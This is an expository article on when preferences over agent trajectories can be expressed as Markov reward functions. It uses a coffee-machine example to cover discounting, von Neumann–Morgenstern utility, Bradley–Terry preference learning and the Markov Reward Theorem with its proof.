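# When preferences over trajectories can be represented by a reward function, and what it means for that reward to be aligned

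## Trajectories, rewards and preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs, called *agents*, learn to act from numerical feedback. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. The designers have to express whatever they want from the agent in those numbers. They can write the reward function by hand, but they often estimate it from human judgements. A person picks the better of two stretches of behaviour, and an algorithm searches for rewards that would explain many such choices.

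This practice rests on two assumptions: that rewards for single steps can capture a person's preferences over long stretches of behaviour, and that the rewards that best explain the person's choices are also the ones an agent should pursue. Neither is guaranteed, but researchers have stated exact conditions under which each holds, using tools largely from economics and decision theory.

### A coffee machine with two states

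An office coffee machine can clog with limescale. Each morning the machine is in one of two *states*, clean or clogged, and the agent looking after it takes one of two *actions*, brewing or descaling. After brewing, a clean machine is still clean the next morning with probability 3/4 and clogged with probability 1/4. A clogged machine stays clogged until the agent descales it, and descaling always works. These figures are the *transition probabilities*, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.

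States, actions and transition probabilities together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Van Roy (2025), in *Specification*, describes a service queue in the same terms (the state is the number of people waiting, and the action is fast or slow service), as well as a shop's inventory and a dialogue. He also requires the state to contain whatever the rewards depend on. If the office cared how many days had passed since the last descaling, the state would need to include a day count as well as "clean" or "clogged".

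A *policy* π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The careful policy brews when the machine is clean and descales when it clogs. The lazy policy always brews.

A *trajectory* is an infinite sequence of states and actions, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). A *partial trajectory* is a finite piece of a trajectory that begins and ends at a state. For example, (clean, brew, clean, brew, clogged) covers two mornings of brewing and ends on the third, when the machine is clogged and nobody has acted yet.

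A *lottery* is a probability distribution over infinite trajectories. A starting state, a policy and the transition probabilities together determine a lottery, so choosing a policy means choosing among lotteries. For example, with a clean machine and the careful policy, the trajectories that begin with the partial trajectory above have total probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16.

### Reward, return and value

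Suppose the office's rewards are these:

| State | Action | Reward r(s, a) | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | brew | 3 | clean (3/4) or clogged (1/4) |
| clean | descale | −3 | clean |
| clogged | brew | 1 | clogged |
| clogged | descale | −3 | clean |

Good coffee is worth 3 and bad coffee 1, while a morning that smells of vinegar costs 3. A *return* combines the rewards along a trajectory into one number. For a partial trajectory the obvious choice is the plain sum, the *partial return*:

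r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}).

For (clean, brew, clean, brew, clogged), this is 3 + 3 = 6. The final state adds nothing because no action follows it.

Over an infinite trajectory the plain sum usually runs off to infinity, and then it can't separate a good trajectory from a better one. Van Roy (2025), in *Objectives*, sets out the standard ways round this. The first is the *discounted return*,

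r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …,

where the *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.8, an endless run of good coffee comes to 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. The factor has a reading as a chance of survival. If after each morning there is a 20% risk that the machine goes to the scrapyard, its expected life is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 mornings, and the expected undiscounted reward over that life equals the discounted return.

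The *value function* of a policy gives the expected discounted return from each state onward:

V_π(s) = E_π[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ].

Van Roy (2024), in *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning*, also defines an optimal value function, which gives for each state the best value that any policy can reach there. For the careful policy with γ = 0.8, the definition yields two equations:

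V(clean) = 3 + 0.8 × [¾ V(clean) + ¼ V(clogged)]

V(clogged) = −3 + 0.8 × V(clean)

The solution for the careful policy is V(clean) = 10 and V(clogged) = 5. The lazy policy gives the same values, so the two policies are equally good at γ = 0.8. At γ = 0.9, the value of a clogged machine is about 14.1 under the careful policy and 10 under the lazy one. At γ = 0.5, it is −0.7 under the careful policy and 2 under the lazy one. The better policy changes with γ even though the rewards in the table stay the same, so the discount factor is as much a part of the office's goals as the rewards are.

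Where no particular discount factor suggests itself, one can let γ approach 1. This leads to the *average reward*, the long-run reward per step:

r̄ = lim (1/T) E[ r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ] as T → ∞.

Under the careful policy, a clean machine lasts four mornings on average before it clogs, and descaling it then takes one morning. The average reward per morning is (4 × 3 − 3)/5 = 1.8. Under the lazy policy, the machine eventually clogs and stays clogged, so the average is 1.

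The average has a blind spot, though. A machine that starts out clogged has the same average under the careful policy as one that starts clean, since a single bad morning vanishes in an infinite run. Van Roy's example is the game of Tetris: if every game ends, every way of playing has an average of zero, although some games plainly went better than others. The remedy is to add up, step by step, how far the reward lies above or below the average. The expected total of these differences from a state onward is the state's *relative value*:

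Ṽ(s) = lim E[ Σ γᵗ (r(s_t, a_t) − r̄) | s₀ = s ] as γ → 1.

A machine that starts clogged earns −3 on the first morning, 4.8 less than the average of 1.8, and is clean from the second morning on. Its relative value is therefore −3.84, which is 4.8 below the clean machine's 0.96. The policy with the higher average reward ranks higher, and relative value breaks ties.

### Rankings and the numbers that represent them

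A reward function and a discount factor together determine a ranking in which the trajectory or lottery with the higher expected return ranks higher, as *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) explains. People, however, start with preferences, finding some outcomes better than others without having assigned numbers to them.

Decision theorists describe a person's preferences with a *preference relation*, written ⪰, where A ⪰ B means the person finds A at least as good as B. If A ⪰ B but not B ⪰ A, the preference is strict; if both hold, the person is indifferent. The usual minimum requirements are *completeness* (for any two items, at least one is as good as the other) and *transitivity* (if A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C, then A ⪰ C). Both are disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions completeness by asking whether a person must be able to compare two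 more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. It also gives the money-pump argument for transitivity, in which someone with circular preferences pays a little for each round of trades and ends up with what they had at the start, but less money.

The relation ⪰ ranks lotteries (probability distributions) over infinite trajectories, so it contains everything the person wants from the agent's behaviour. A second relation, ⪰∂, ranks partial trajectories. Nobody can inspect an infinite trajectory, let alone a lottery over them, so in practice the person can only be asked about the second ranking, as Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*.

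The bridge from rankings to numbers is a *representation theorem*. In the account that Dean, in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, gives to economics students, such a theorem has three ingredients: some observable data, a model with a hidden quantity in it, and a list of conditions on the data that hold exactly when the model fits. The simplest one concerns a finite set of options. A function u with

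u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ⪰ B

exists if and only if ⪰ is complete and transitive. One direction is immediate, because the ordering of numbers is itself complete and transitive. For the other, take the options one at a time and give each newcomer a number that fits its place among those already there. There is always room, since between any two numbers lies another. The gain is that a claim about something invisible, the person's utility, turns into a claim about their comparisons, which an observer can check.

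There is usually also a second result about how precisely the data determine the function. In the finite case, they determine only the order of its values. Dean's example is a customer who ranks Jaffa Cakes above Kit Kats and Kit Kats above crisps. The numbers 3, 2, 1 represent this ranking, but so do 100, 10, −100 and any other three numbers in the same order, so it is pointless to ask whether the customer likes Kit Kats twice as much as crisps.

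Ranking outcomes is not enough to define rewards, because rewards have to be added up and averaged. The encyclopedia illustrates this with two 50-50 gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four outcomes unchanged, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5 compared with 3.

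Preferences between lotteries supply the missing information. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If they judge lotteries by expected utility, Bangkok's utility must be three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 0.75; if Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4. Only the zero point and the unit can be chosen freely, so utility is unique up to *positive linear transformation*, meaning that u can be replaced by a·u + b for any a above zero. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s which conditions on a ranking of lotteries guarantee that such a function exists.

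A utility function of their kind would give each whole trajectory a number. A reward function must also break that number down into contributions from single steps, each depending only on the state and action of that step. Not every reasonable-looking ranking allows this. So the first question is when a reward function exists that *expresses* a person's ranking, meaning that comparing the totals it yields reproduces the ranking exactly. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives a theorem of the kind just described, in which five axioms on preferences are necessary and sufficient for such a reward function to exist.

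### Learning rewards from choices

Even when a suitable reward function exists, it may be too hard for anyone to write down. Chess is an easy case, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. For richer settings, *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) compares the designer to King Midas, who got what he asked for and starved. Similarly, if the coffee machine's manager sets a reward of 3 for every morning of brewing and forgets about taste, the agent will never descale the machine.

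*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses human choices. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. Pairs that the person can't compare are left out of the data. In the simplest form, each record is a triple (h, h′, y), where h and h′ are partial trajectories and y is 1 if the person chose h and 0 if they chose h′.

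People are not perfectly consistent, above all when two clips are nearly as good as each other. The usual model therefore gives every partial trajectory a score and lets the gap between two scores set the probability of choosing one over the other:

p(h, h′) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(score(h) − score(h′))}).

This is the logistic or Bradley–Terry formula. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings yields an estimate of who will win. To fit the model, an algorithm adjusts the rewards behind the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which means minimising

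−Σ [ y log p(h, h′) + (1 − y) log p(h′, h) ]

over all the triples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the same formula as the standard way to train reward models for language models, with two answers to a prompt in place of the two clips.

Choice probabilities depend only on the gap between scores, so the data can't determine the scores themselves. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states that adding the same constant to every score leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. This is harmless when training an agent because, as *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes, a uniform shift in the returns of all trajectories does not affect which policy is best. The data do reflect the size of the gaps. If a person picks h over h′ in 73 of 100 showings, for example, the best-fitting gap is about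 1. Under this model, a person's wavering reveals how strongly they prefer one option to another, as lotteries did in the holiday example. Someone who never wavered would reveal only the order of their preferences.

The score still has to be defined. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) follows the 2017 framework, which it treats as standard, and takes the score to be the total reward within the clip. Suppose someone in the office sees two one-morning clips that both start with a clogged machine. In the first, the agent brews and the machine stays clogged, for a total of 1. In the second, the agent descales and the machine ends up clean, for a total of −3. If totals determine the choice, the gap of 4 means the person should pick the brewing clip 98 times in 100. But a person thinking about the rest of the week may well pick the descaling clip. An algorithm that assumes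 totals would then infer that this person enjoys descaling, whereas an algorithm whose score included what is expected to happen after the clip could attribute the same choice to a wish for good coffee.

A reward function might predict every choice a person makes between clips and still lead an agent to pursue the wrong futures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the learned reward is used to train an agent, not to compare trajectories, and that this mismatch can lead to inferior policies. The second question is therefore when the reward function r̂ that a learner infers from choices between partial trajectories expresses the person's ranking ⪰ of lotteries over infinite ones. Marklund and Van Roy call a reward function that does so *aligned*, and their alignment theorem gives conditions under which a learner can obtain one even from a person whose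 beliefs about the future are wrong.

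## The axioms under which preferences can be written as rewards

If a ranking of outcomes satisfies the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, every outcome has a utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney, adds a fifth axiom, which guarantees that this utility breaks down into rewards for single steps. The reward hypothesis, which comes from Richard Sutton, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some reward. The five axioms specify the goals for which it is true.

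The outcomes here are *histories*, finite sequences of steps in which each step pairs an observation with an action. In the office the observation is the state of the coffee machine, and three steps will recur:

| Symbol | Step | What the office gets |
|---|---|---|
| g | (clean, brew) | good coffee |
| b | (clogged, brew) | bad coffee |
| d | (clogged, descale) | a smell of vinegar |

A dot joins steps, so d·g·g is a morning of descaling followed by two mornings of good coffee. The symbol ε stands for the empty history, which has no steps. If A is a lottery over histories, t·A is the same lottery with the step t added to the front of every history. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise, and A ~ B means indifference between A and B.

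### Four axioms and a utility

The first two axioms are *completeness* and *transitivity*, the usual minimum requirements on a ranking, applied here to lotteries. A manager who states no preference between g·g and b·b·b satisfies completeness if she finds them equally good, but not if she can't compare them.

If she ranks g·g above g, and g above b, transitivity requires her to rank g·g above b as well.

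*Independence* requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. For every lottery C and every p strictly between 0 and 1,

A ⪰ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ⪰ pB + (1 − p)C.

If the manager prefers g to b, she must also prefer a coin toss between g and d to one between b and d. Economists were slow to accept this axiom, but *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a simple argument for it, in which the coin has already landed but nobody has looked at it. If it shows tails, the manager gets d whichever toss she chooses. If it shows heads, she gets g or b, and she prefers g.

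*Continuity* requires that if A ⪰ B ⪰ C, then for some probability p the person is indifferent between B and the lottery pA + (1 − p)C. For example, a manager who ranks good coffee above bad coffee and bad coffee above vinegar might find bad coffee exactly as good as a 2/3 chance of good coffee and a 1/3 chance of vinegar. A manager who would accept no risk of vinegar, however small, to get good coffee violates the axiom, because no value of p makes her indifferent.

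The utility theorem states that a ranking of lotteries satisfies these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that gives each lottery the probability-weighted average of its histories' utilities and reproduces the ranking, so that A ⪰ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). As in the holiday example, the ranking determines u except for its zero point and unit.

The proof defines u as 1 for the best outcome, 0 for the worst, and the break-even probability for every outcome in between. For the three one-step histories, this makes u(g) = 1, u(d) = 0 and u(b) = 2/3. Multiplying these by 6 and subtracting 3 gives 3, −3 and 1, which are the rewards for these steps in the office's table.

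### A reward that needs the whole past

Once every history has a utility, a reward follows at once. Let the reward for taking step t after history h be the resulting change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

These rewards add up correctly because neighbouring terms cancel. Along d·g·g the sum is

[u(d) − u(ε)] + [u(d·g) − u(d)] + [u(d·g·g) − u(d·g)] = u(d·g·g) − u(ε).

The four axioms are already enough for *some* reward to express the ranking, but that reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose the manager wants one good coffee for a visitor and doesn't care what the machine does otherwise. Then g earns a reward of 1 the first time and 0 every time after that. An agent that sees only this morning's state and action can't tell which reward g will earn.

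A reward of this kind is also no more compact than the ranking it came from. The office has four possible steps, so there are 4¹⁰ (more than a million) sequences of ten steps, and under the utility theorem each can have its own number. A *Markov reward* r(t) depends only on the latest step, so it needs just four numbers. Such a reward exists only if the preferences satisfy a further condition on how the value of a history changes when another step comes before it.

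### Temporal γ-Indifference

The condition concerns the size of preferences, so the first task is to express size without mentioning utilities. Suppose A is better than B by as much as C is better than D. In utilities,

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), or u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C).

Halving both sides turns each into the utility of a coin toss, and the statement becomes one about preferences alone:

½A + ½D ~ ½B + ½C.

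The same trick works if the first gap is α times the second. Start from u(A) − u(B) = α[u(C) − u(D)], move the negative terms across and divide by 1 + α. The result is

1/(1+α) A + α/(1+α) D ~ 1/(1+α) B + α/(1+α) C.

Now put a step t in front of two lotteries A and B. The idea behind the fifth axiom is that an earlier step may change how much the future matters, but not which future is better or by what proportion. The gap between t·A and t·B should therefore be the gap between A and B multiplied by a factor γ(t) that depends on t alone. Written as an indifference between lotteries, this is *Temporal γ-Indifference*. For all lotteries A and B and every step t,

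1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A,

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1.

With γ(t) = 1, all the weights are one half, so the person faces two equally likely histories, must put t in front of one of them, and doesn't mind which. With γ(t) = 0.8, the weights are 5/9 and 4/9. With γ(t) = 0, the axiom reduces to t·A ~ t·B, so nothing that comes after t matters. This suits a step that ends an episode, such as sending the machine to the scrapyard.

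The discount factor can differ from step to step. Suppose brewing with a clogged machine carries a 20% risk of burning it out and no other step carries any risk. If we interpret discounting as a chance of survival, γ(b) is 0.8, and γ(g) and γ(d) are 1.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

The *Markov Reward Theorem* states that a ranking of lotteries over histories satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and Temporal γ-Indifference if and only if there are a utility u, a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that

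1. u(ε) = 0;
2. u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h) for every step t and history h;
3. A ⪰ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B);
4. the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its histories.

Applying the second line repeatedly gives a discounted sum. For three steps,

u(t₁·t₂·t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁) γ(t₂) r(t₃).

To prove that the axioms yield such a reward, begin with the utility theorem, which supplies a u with the third and fourth properties. Its zero point is free, so set u(ε) = 0. Define the reward of a step as the utility of the history that consists of that step alone, r(t) = u(t). What remains is the second property, and comparing h with the empty history delivers it. With A = h and B = ε, Temporal γ-Indifference reads

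1/(1+γ(t)) (t·h) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) ε ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) t + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) h.

Indifferent lotteries have equal utilities, and the utility of a lottery is an average. Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) therefore gives

u(t·h) + γ(t) u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t) u(h).

Since u(ε) is 0 and u(t) is r(t), this is u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

In the other direction, suppose that u, r and γ have the four properties. The utility theorem then gives the first four axioms. Averaging the second property over the histories in a lottery A gives u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A), and the same holds for B. Hence

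u(t·A) − γ(t) u(A) = r(t) = u(t·B) − γ(t) u(B).

Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + γ(t) gives the two sides of Temporal γ-Indifference, which completes the proof. The revised version of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also comes with a formalisation in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

Under the theorem's uniqueness clause, the ranking determines r up to multiplication by a positive number, and γ is the function that satisfies the fifth axiom. Unless the person is indifferent between all lotteries, γ is unique, because any strict preference between A and B fixes γ(t) as the ratio of the two gaps. A constant can be added to utilities without changing the ranking, but not to these rewards, because the empty history must be worth 0. Adding a constant to every reward can also change the ranking because the histories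 being compared can differ in length, and the longer one receives the constant more times. For example, if r(d) = −3, the manager would rather have nothing happen than a morning of descaling. Adding 4 to every reward would make r(d) equal to 1 and reverse that preference.

### Reading rewards off a manager's answers

The theorem also shows how to recover rewards and discounts from comparisons. Set u(ε) = 0 and choose the unit so that u(g) = 3. Suppose the manager then reports four indifferences:

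| She is indifferent between | and | It follows that |
|---|---|---|
| ε | ½ g + ½ d | r(d) = −3 |
| b | ⅓ g + ⅔ ε | r(b) = 1 |
| g | 5/9 (g·g) + 4/9 ε | u(g·g) = 5.4 and γ(g) = 0.8 |
| d·g | 1/5 d + 4/5 ε | u(d·g) = −0.6 and γ(d) = 0.8 |

The discounts come from the theorem's second property. For example, u(d·g) = r(d) + γ(d) u(g) becomes −0.6 = −3 + 3γ(d), so γ(d) is 0.8.

These answers settle the utility of a three-step history about which nobody has asked her:

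u(d·g·g) = −3 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.64 × 3 = 1.32.

Since 1.32 is 44% of 3, she should be indifferent between d·g·g and a lottery with a 44% chance of g and a 56% chance of nothing. If she names 60% as her break-even point, her answers violate at least one of the five axioms. An observer can therefore test the axioms on short histories before relying on a reward function for long ones.

An algorithm in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* does much the same for every step. It sorts the one-step histories and those in which a step occurs twice in a row, searches for their break-even points, and computes each discount as γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. For g this is 5.4/3 − 1 = 0.8. The formula fails for a step whose reward is exactly 0, but the discount can then be computed from a history such as t·g, in which something of known value follows t.

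### What the axioms leave to assumptions

The theorem is about rankings of lotteries over finite histories, while the reward hypothesis is about goals, agents and sums. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* connects the two with assumptions about what the words of the hypothesis mean. These assumptions fix how to read a phrase rather than restrict what a person may want, as the axioms do, so someone can reject one without thinking any preference irrational.

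"Goals and purposes" here means a ranking of lotteries over finite histories of the agent's observations and actions. This ranking does not depend on the environment's transition probabilities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) calls this separation an advantage of expected utility theory, because designers can specify what they want even in an environment too complex for them to understand.

Comparing policies takes another assumption, because an agent may run for ever while every history is finite. Policy π₁ is at least as good as π₂ if, from some number of steps onward, the lottery over histories that π₁ produces is always at least as good as the one that π₂ produces. "Cumulative sum" has a parallel meaning, in which π₁ is at least as good if its expected discounted sum is eventually always at least as large. Suppose the office doesn't discount and starts with a clogged machine. The expected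 totals under its two policies are then:

| Mornings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful policy | −3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Lazy policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The lazy policy is ahead for four mornings, but the careful one overtakes it on the fifth and stays ahead, so the careful policy is better. Ranking policies this way also agrees with ranking them by average reward and breaking ties by relative value.

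The ranking of policies can be incomplete even though the ranking of lotteries is complete. If one policy earns 0, 2, 0, 2, … and another earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, their running totals are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, … and 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, …. The lead changes at every step, so neither policy is at least as good as the other.

Finally, the simplest version of the theorem assumes that the agent's own observations contain everything the goal depends on. But the office manager can taste the coffee, while the agent may have only a limescale sensor. In such cases, the theorem applies to histories of the designer's observations. The designer calculates each reward, multiplies it by the discounts accumulated so far, and gives the result to the agent, which only has to add up the values it receives.

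In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) draw a related distinction between the form of a goal and its meaning, comparing rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its semantics. A reward of 7 has a meaning only once there are rules for combining rewards into a value and for deriving a preference from that value. The office's table of rewards, for instance, can favour either policy, depending on γ. Conversely, two reward functions that differ only by a positive factor mean the same thing, much as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event. Abel and Ho count the assumptions about goals and policies as "semantic axioms", and they expect other choices to be just as reasonable. If so, the theorem settles the reward hypothesis only under one natural interpretation.

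### Other routes to a sum of rewards

Economists arrived at discounted sums much earlier, and without lotteries. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) took as given a utility function over infinite consumption programmes and showed that a few simple postulates about it imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. According to HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, he did not derive these postulates from preferences until 1972.

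*Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) gives a cleaner statement with two main axioms. *Stationarity* requires that putting the same consumption in front of two programmes, and so delaying both by one period, never changes their order. *Initial-tradeoff independence* requires that trade-offs between today and tomorrow don't depend on what comes later. Together with technical conditions, mainly continuity and a limit on the influence of the remote future, these axioms hold exactly when the person maximises a discounted sum with one constant factor between 0 and 1.

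Trade-offs between periods measure utility differences here, as lotteries do for von Neumann and Morgenstern. If someone is indifferent between a particular improvement today and a particular improvement tomorrow, the two utility gaps are equal after discounting. Koopmans required people to rank every conceivable programme, which unintentionally forces utility to be bounded. Bleichrodt and colleagues fix this by requiring people to rank only programmes whose discounted sum is finite, and they identify those programmes from preferences alone.

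Lotteries allow a more general result. Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, applied stationarity to lotteries over consumption streams and obtained

U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c) U(y),

where c is today's consumption, y is the stream that follows, and B(c) is always below 1. This is the second property of the Markov Reward Theorem with consumption in place of steps. A constant discount needs one more axiom, namely that preferences between lotteries over the first two periods don't depend on later consumption. Epstein also considered a coin toss that decides which of two streams arrives now and which comes one period late, after a fixed consumption c. People with these preferences want the delay to fall on the worse stream. Temporal γ-Indifference restores the balance by replacing the fair coin with a biased one.

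Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, applied this kind of reasoning to Markov decision processes. In the paper's motivating example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and it can jump down to a lower path but never climb back. The low path is worth 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50. These utilities don't seem irrational, but with γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the best ways of walking make the high path worth −30 and the middle one −20, which reverses their order. The same reversal happens with any constant discount below 1.

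The objects that Pitis ranks are pairs of a starting state and a policy. Alongside four axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind there are three more. Actions that the agent never gets to take don't matter. Plans made before an action agree with preferences after it. And the far future eventually ceases to matter. From these seven it follows that

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)],

where aΠ means taking action a and then following policy Π, and s′ is the next state.

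Here Γ(s, a) may exceed 1. An older argument against this is that repeating a step with a factor above 1 before a good trajectory would drive utility to infinity. Pitis replies that many such repetitions are impossible (a chess player, for example, can't keep repeating the same opening pawn move), and that nobody needs preferences about impossible sequences. The Markov Reward Theorem requires γ(t) ≤ 1, so it excludes some preferences that the seven axioms allow.

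For any constant discount γ below 1, Pitis constructs rewards under which the optimal policy stays optimal and has the right value. These rewards may still rank the other policies incorrectly. This does not affect an agent that finds the optimal policy, but it can mislead one that has to choose between two suboptimal policies.

Pitis also objects to ranking trajectories at all. If an agent takes a serious risk and nothing goes wrong, it is unclear whether a person should judge what happened or what could have happened, and in the second case they must guess how the agent would have coped. Ranking pairs of states and policies avoids this ambiguity, but the paper concedes that there is no obvious way to ask people about such pairs. This is a serious drawback for learning from human choices, since people can't watch a policy the way they can watch a clip.

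Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh return to finite trajectories and add only one axiom to the four. *Memorylessness* requires that a shared past never affects the comparison of two futures, so that t·A ⪰ t·B exactly when A ⪰ B. The axioms then give each step t a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t), with u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) u(h). This follows because preferences over futures are the same with or without t before them, so u(t·h) and u(h) can differ only in zero point and unit. The shift in the zero point is r(t), and the change of unit is m(t).

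A stronger axiom, *Additivity*, makes every multiplier equal to 1. It allows one past to replace another even when the futures that follow it are only parts of larger lotteries. Start from the trivial indifference ½h + ½ε ~ ½ε + ½h and put t in front of the first half on each side. Additivity says that the indifference survives:

½(t·h) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½h.

This is Temporal γ-Indifference with γ(t) = 1, applied to h and the empty history. Under the axiom, one can ignore the parts of a trajectory that are already fixed and optimise each open part separately.

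Under an even stronger axiom, only the first and last states matter, so a trajectory's utility is the difference between the numbers assigned to those two states. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that chess has a goal of this kind and gymnastics does not.

Memorylessness and Additivity correspond to two versions of the fifth axiom. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* states that Additivity is equivalent to γ(t) = 1 for every step t, and that Memorylessness is equivalent to allowing any γ(t) ≥ 0. The second equivalence actually holds only for γ(t) > 0, which is also what the proof uses. If γ(t) = 0, then t·A and t·B are equally good even when A is strictly better than B, and Memorylessness forbids that. The exception matters because the Markov Reward Theorem uses a discount of 0 to represent the end of an episode.

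A more recent axiomatisation concerns agents that deliberately choose at random. Many algorithms pick action a in state s with probability proportional to e^{βQ(s, a)}, where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. They also add a bonus for randomness, or *entropy*, to each state's value. With β = 1 and three actions worth 10 each, the state is worth 10 + ln 3, or about 11.1, but under the independence axiom a random draw among the three is worth exactly 10.

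Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, removes the conflict by applying Independence only to chance events in the environment. Separate axioms for the agent's own choices require that better actions be more likely and that the relative odds of two actions not depend on what else is available. A further axiom ties the probability of an action to the value the agent would lose without it. These conditions single out the exponential rule and the entropy bonus, though Pitis acknowledges that the last axiom is strong and that much of the result depends on it. The choice rule has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula for human choices between two clips, but the derivation doesn't support that formula because it needs at least three options. With only two, the axiom about relative odds doesn't force the exponential form.

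### When a history is the whole outcome

The Markov Reward Theorem treats a finite history as a complete outcome, as if nothing happened afterward. With γ(t) = 1 for every step, the utility of a history is its partial return. Then d·g·g is worth −3 + 3 + 3 = 3 and b·b·b is worth 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the manager should be indifferent between them. But if the office has to keep using the machine, she probably won't be, because b·b·b leaves it clogged and d·g·g probably leaves it clean.

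Suppose she scores a history h by adding the value V of its final state to the total reward along h. We write this score as w(h), and it appears later as the *bootstrapped return*. Each step now has to record the state it leads to, as in (clogged, descale, clean). The theorem allows this because it holds for any countable set of steps.

Putting a step t in front of a non-empty history adds r(t) to the total and does not change the final state. The differences in score between non-empty histories therefore stay the same, so Temporal γ-Indifference holds for them with γ(t) = 1. If at least two of them have different scores, γ(t) must equal 1.

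The empty history breaks the pattern. Call its score v₀. For a non-empty history h and the empty history, the axiom requires

w(t·h) + v₀ = w(t) + w(h).

Both sides contain r(t), the rewards along h, and the value of the state where h ends. Cancelling these terms leaves v₀ = V(s′), where s′ is the state t leads to. Since this must hold for every step, V must be the same at every state that a step can reach.

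For instance, suppose the manager adds nothing for a clogged machine and 4.8 for a clean one, the difference between their relative values under the careful policy. The steps (clogged, descale, clean) and (clean, brew, clean) score 1.8 and 7.8 separately and 4.8 together, so v₀ must be 4.8. But (clean, brew, clogged) and (clogged, brew, clogged) score 3 and 1 separately and 4 together, which requires v₀ to be 0, so no single v₀ works for both pairs.

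The contradiction arises because there is only one empty history. If each state had its own, with the score V(s), the equation would balance for every step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define an empty trajectory for each state but give them all utility 0, which implies that it doesn't matter which state one is in when nothing more will happen. That is reasonable for finished outcomes. But a manager who expects the machine to keep running can have preferences over whole futures that satisfy every axiom and still violate Temporal γ-Indifference when she compares clips.

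## Preferences that no reward function can express

The Markov Reward Theorem holds in both directions, so if a ranking of lotteries violates any of the five axioms, no Markov reward expresses it. Earlier, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind but can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only through a reward function. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward conveys.

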